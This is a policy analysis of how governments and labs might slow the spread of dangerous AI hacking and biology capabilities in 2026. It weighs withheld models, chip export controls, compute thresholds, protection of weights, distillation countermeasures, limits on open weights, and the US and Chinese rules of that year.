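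Withholding a model also hinders outside safety research. AISI says some of its work on model transparency requires access to weights. Fable 5's classifiers also flag requests about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, so they may hinder people trying to make such systems safer. Researchers can do a lot with older open-weight models, and AISI tested Mythos Preview without waiting for a public release. But researchers can't learn how a withheld model behaves by studying an older one, and a lab that chooses its own examiners can leave out the most critical ones. Letting an independent body choose some of the examiners can reduce this problem.

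Some critics think the main purpose of Project Glasswing is publicity. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of publishing details. He has a good argument about finding flaws, but Mythos Preview had a much clearer lead in building attacks. Anthropic could still be right about the danger even if it benefits from the attention.

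Another suspected reason for the delay is a reported shortage of computing power. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* puts Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic may have waited until it had a model that was cheaper to run, though the prices don't prove this. Defenders can use the extra months whatever the lab's motive, but the motive matters for predicting when the delay will end. A lab that is short of chips will release the model once it has enough, whether or not the repairs are finished. Labs could address this suspicion by publishing their release conditions in advance.

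Withholding a model can be useful even if rivals will release similar ones, because the delay gives defenders time to repair flaws. Mozilla repaired hundreds in a few months. The most practical objection to withholding is that the capabilities will spread anyway, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted on traeai, called GLM-5.3 "another step towards the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities". How a rival releases its model also matters. GPT-5.5 went on sale in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but OpenAI could monitor customers and block requests, which nobody can do when people run GLM-5.3 on their own hardware.

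Restricting a use loses most of its value once outsiders can download a model that does the same job and has no working safeguards. Outsiders could probably download such a model for finding flaws by the end of August 2026, and from then on Anthropic's restrictions on that use mainly inconvenienced defenders. Z.ai's own table still showed a gap in building attacks, with 105 successes in two hours for GLM-5.3 and 181 for Anthropic's model, so Anthropic still had a reason to check who was asking for help with them.

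## Choosing controls on the spread of a capability

A lab that holds back its own model can't stop another developer from publishing a similar one. Governments can try to slow that developer, or to keep attackers from getting the other things they need. Most available controls cause a delay of months, so a government that chooses one also has to decide what to do in the meantime.

### The case for nonproliferation

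Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous ability from spreading, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for applying it to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They want to keep AI that could help someone make a bioweapon or attack critical infrastructure away from terrorists and small rogue states. They would deal with rival superpowers through deterrence.

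One proposal starts with advanced AI chips, which governments would treat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence listing the chips, the buyer and any planned resale, and inspectors would check that the chips' locations matched the records. A chip can also estimate its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks, and it could shut down if it was in the wrong country.

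Hendrycks and colleagues also want labs to vet staff and limit access to model weights to people who need it, to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model on principle. They think that keeping out the best state spies would take years and drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They argue that publishing dangerous weights could be far worse than having a rival superpower steal them, because publication also makes the weights available to terrorists. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist.

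Finally, labs would build safeguards into their models to detect and refuse dangerous requests. These safeguards depend on the rest of the plan because, as *Beyond the Binary* points out, people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

### Toner's objection

Toner breaks the usual argument for nonproliferation into five steps:

1. AI is becoming much better at programming, science and similar work.
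2. These abilities could eventually make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new bioweapon.
3. Enough people want to do such things that somebody will try.
4. Society can't yet reliably prevent these attacks, and a single one could be catastrophic.
5. Strict nonproliferation is therefore the only way to manage the risk.

Toner accepts all of the argument except its conclusion. A control can target the frontier, meaning the most advanced model at the time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Governments can track the huge numbers of chips that the most advanced models need. But preventing terrorist misuse requires controlling a fixed capability, and the cost of reaching one keeps falling, so a government has to watch more people every year.

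Toner shows where this leads by imagining that the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive each year and catch a smaller share of the people who could build a bomb.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare controls on AI with nuclear nonproliferation, which took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get. They say AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rivals can match a new model within months. To contain a capability for long, governments would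 have to restrict open-weight models and then paid access to closed ones, and might end up deciding what researchers can publish.

They base their warning on the history of encryption policy. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

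Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that chips are the physical bottleneck. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train models and their benchmark scores. This correlation is a good reason to expect chips to limit who can build the next frontier model, but it doesn't show that the same ability will still need as many chips in three years. Chips hardly limit who can run a published model, since three or four rented chips can hold a compressed copy of GLM-5.3.

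### Delay, and abilities that favour attackers

Even a temporary control may be worth having if defenders use the time it gives them. Toner supports limited efforts to delay wide availability, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run. Toner also finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, only want to delay open releases by a year or two. Supporters and critics of nonproliferation therefore disagree more about the long term than about the next year.

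A harder problem is that some capabilities may permanently favour attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders have coped with powerful tools before. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders used them too and often had better access to the software. An engineered virus is different because it copies itself and a vaccine may take years to reach everyone. If people can't adapt in time, the only option left is to prevent the attack.

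The danger of a capability is the best argument for strict controls, but it shows only that they would be valuable if they worked. Greater danger doesn't make a capability more expensive to copy. The argument does justify giving up more for each month of delay and relying more on controls that don't weaken as training gets cheaper, which for biology means controls on physical materials.

Both approaches can also fail. Toner admits that defenders may not keep up if AI improves very quickly and several new threats arrive at once. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that preparing hospitals, schools and power companies requires many public bodies to work together, which the US government does badly. But they warn that a country relying on nonproliferation alone would have no other defence if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

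### What each control can stop

The main controls affect different kinds of outsider. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Control | Whom it stops | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Well-funded developers in the targeted countries | Several months, possibly up to two years |
| Reporting thresholds for training compute | Nobody directly | None |
| Protection of weights | Thieves, except perhaps the best state hackers | Until someone publishes an equivalent |
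| Measures against distillation | Developers who copy a lab's outputs | Weeks to several months |
| Limits on publishing weights | Small teams that build on released models | None to about three months if one country acts alone, longer if all do |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Anyone who has to buy the DNA | Possibly years, but only in biology |

**Chip export controls.** The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. Suppose the controls leave a Chinese developer with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have. If the computing needed for a capability falls sixfold a year, the developer reaches it later by

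ln 4 / ln 6 ≈ 0.77 years,

or about nine months. If the requirement only halves each year, the delay is two years. Both figures are probably too high for any single capability, because a developer can move chips from other projects to the one it cares about most.

Export controls can't stop a small team from renting a few chips, and Toner calls them useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. They still slow small teams indirectly, because a team waiting to download Moonshot's or Z.ai's next model has to wait longer if those companies are short of chips.

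Toner is also pessimistic about using location-tracking chips against terrorists, but thinks such features could help the United States and China verify each other's compliance with an agreement about advanced AI. That would be a control on frontier development, which involves too many chips to hide easily.

**Reporting thresholds.** Some laws require developers to report on models trained with more than a set number of operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶. A California law from later in 2025 uses the same number. A reporting threshold helps the government identify which models to examine, but it doesn't stop anyone from training one.

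A threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses important models, since Anthropic trained some of its frontier models in 2026 with less. It is even worse at tracking a fixed capability. To put numbers on Toner's uranium example, suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations to reach a dangerous ability this year, and regulators lower the threshold sixfold each year to keep up. After five years the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²² operations. A run of that size costs around $18,000 at today's chip prices, so university students would have to register their projects.

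**Protection of weights.** A thief who copies a withheld model gets the finished capability at once, so security matters most in the first months, when nobody else has an equivalent. Even successful security can't extend the replication gap beyond the time other developers need to build their own, which for hacking ability is about four to seven months by AISI's July estimate. Protecting the weights is still one of the easiest controls to justify, because it takes nothing away from legitimate users and labs have their own reasons to pay for it.

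**Measures against distillation.** Labs can hide a model's raw reasoning, ban suspicious accounts and detect requests that look like attempts to collect training data. If distillation lets a developer get four times as much out of its computing power, ending it would delay that developer by nine months, the same as losing three-quarters of its chips. No lab could end it completely, though, because copiers can switch to another developer's model, as academics did when OpenAI hid o1's reasoning.

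Blocking dangerous uses is more effective than blocking copying in general. If Fable 5 sends every request about hacking to an older model, other developers can't use the answers to train Fable's hacking ability into their own models, though they can still copy its general programming skill.

American officials have also considered punishing the copiers. Tech Policy Press reports that some had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare, and another idea was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions might discourage the next campaign, but they can't remove copies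 of a model people have already downloaded. Liability for hosting would mostly affect law-abiding companies that rent Chinese models from American providers, and it wouldn't affect attackers with private copies.

**Limits on publishing weights** affect small teams most directly, but only if the countries with the best open-weight models take part. If the United States alone had banned publication, small teams would still have had the best open-weight models, which are Chinese. If China alone had banned it, they would have fallen about three months further behind. A joint ban could last longer, but it would need the kind of international agreement that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for expert virologist models.

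American export law has so far not restricted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models, which exempted models whose weights were public. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. An article in Just Security argues that controls on exporting open models would force developers to check who their users were, which would defeat the purpose of open release, and would do little to prevent misuse inside the United States.

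**Screening of physical inputs.** Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Toner supports this, as do Kapoor and Narayanan. Screening works whether a customer learned biology from a withheld model, a downloaded one or a textbook, so it remains useful when a model's price falls. But a dangerous customer needs only one supplier that doesn't check. No comparable control exists for hacking, where an attacker needs little more than a computer and a model.

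### American policy in 2026

President Trump signed the executive order calling for voluntary 30-day reviews of new models on 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review would take place before a company released a model even to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials would use a secret set of tests to decide which models had enough hacking ability to qualify. These tests measure the ability itself, which avoids the main fault of compute thresholds. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly does not require a licence or permit.

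Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, telling Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The rule would also have covered the company's own foreign employees.

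The government feared that attackers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. This fear was reasonable in principle, because anyone who defeated the safeguards would have the withheld capability without having to reproduce it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. Nobody has published enough about the weakness to show whether it justified shutting off the models.

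In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Both models were available to their usual users again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities future models to test before release. Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a safeguard failure is.

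The directive took effect within hours because the weights were on computers that Anthropic controlled. Four days later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which no government could have switched off. The directive also took the models away from defenders as well as attackers, so it was a poor way to gain time for repairs.

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for the voluntary tests. American open-weight models were exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, citing American media, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the tests would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. An exempt model might still face a test later if its abilities improved sharply. The White House had no plans to publish the framework. In mid-October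 it was still secret and outsiders didn't know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Exempting open-weight models looks backwards, because testing before release is more valuable for them than for closed models. A lab can repair or withdraw a closed model after release, but the developer of an open one can't. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about a proposed bill in *AI #179 Part 2*, arguing that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any model as long as it is open. Tech Policy Press takes a middle position, arguing that governments shouldn't ban open models but should require their developers to reduce the risks too.

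For now the exemption probably does little harm. The best American open-weight model is about six months behind the frontier, so government testers should already have seen similar abilities in a closed model. That would change if an American company released an open-weight model near the frontier. The larger gap is that the framework doesn't cover Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open-weight models.

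### China's draft rules

China has encouraged open-weight models while keeping the option of restricting them. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and cooperation, but also for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

On 16 October, China's government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list. The proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a licence to export technology for finding software flaws with AI. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions would also apply to models with more than 2 trillion weights.

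The draft makes a large exception for open release. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, Xinhua, 2026) explains that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Companies that publish new models would get an automatic licence, in most cases as soon as they applied. Selling access through an API or an app wouldn't count as exporting the model, but installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would.

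The government has also introduced temporary registration while it considers the draft. On 22 October an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the new rules had not stopped the leading Chinese releases.

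The size limit is a poor measure of danger. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would have exceeded it, and GLM-5.3, with 753 billion, would not have, even though GLM-5.3 is better at hacking by most published results. The rule on technology for finding flaws might still cover GLM-5.3, depending on how officials interpret it.

The automatic licences matter more to small teams elsewhere, because once companies have to apply for a licence, officials can start refusing some applications without a new law. Plans that depend on downloading the next Chinese model, or that assume attackers will be able to, should allow for such refusals.

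### The argument over open weights

Defenders use open-weight models too, partly because safeguards on closed models can block their work. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, describes an incident in which users of a closed model unintentionally launched a serious cyberattack. Safeguards prevented other closed models from helping with the defence, and defenders succeeded with an open-weight model instead. This is one case, told by a supporter of open models, but the problem is general because a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out.

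Open models also let hospitals, universities and small companies work on sensitive data without sending it to an AI lab. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would push these users towards Chinese models without slowing China. That seems right, since the best open-weight model is already Chinese.

The main argument against publishing weights is that nobody can take them back. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay on open models, points out that most of the defences Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed assume that attackers don't have the weights. Once attackers have them, monitoring, refusals and account bans all stop working at once.

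When Lawfare published a newsletter by Tom Uren on 26 June (Uren (2026)), the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was still well behind Mythos Preview at hacking. Uren's argument that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute over access to Mythos moot was therefore premature.

A few months later, Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, went further and wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but no sudden jump in risk. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, and which had been public for over a month with little visible effect.

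A rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" understated a period of expensive and difficult repair. He still thought some people had exaggerated, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos.

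Lambert's comparison has a serious weakness. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had spent almost five months fixing flaws that would still have been open to an attacker with Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 is also worse than Mythos at building attacks. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened in April, and may partly show that the delay worked.

What happened in October doesn't prove the opposite either, because more disclosed flaws can mean that defenders are finding more of them, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. To learn how much harm open weights do, investigators would have to find out which models attackers used and whether the attackers could have done the same with older tools. That evidence will be hard to get, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with any AI company.
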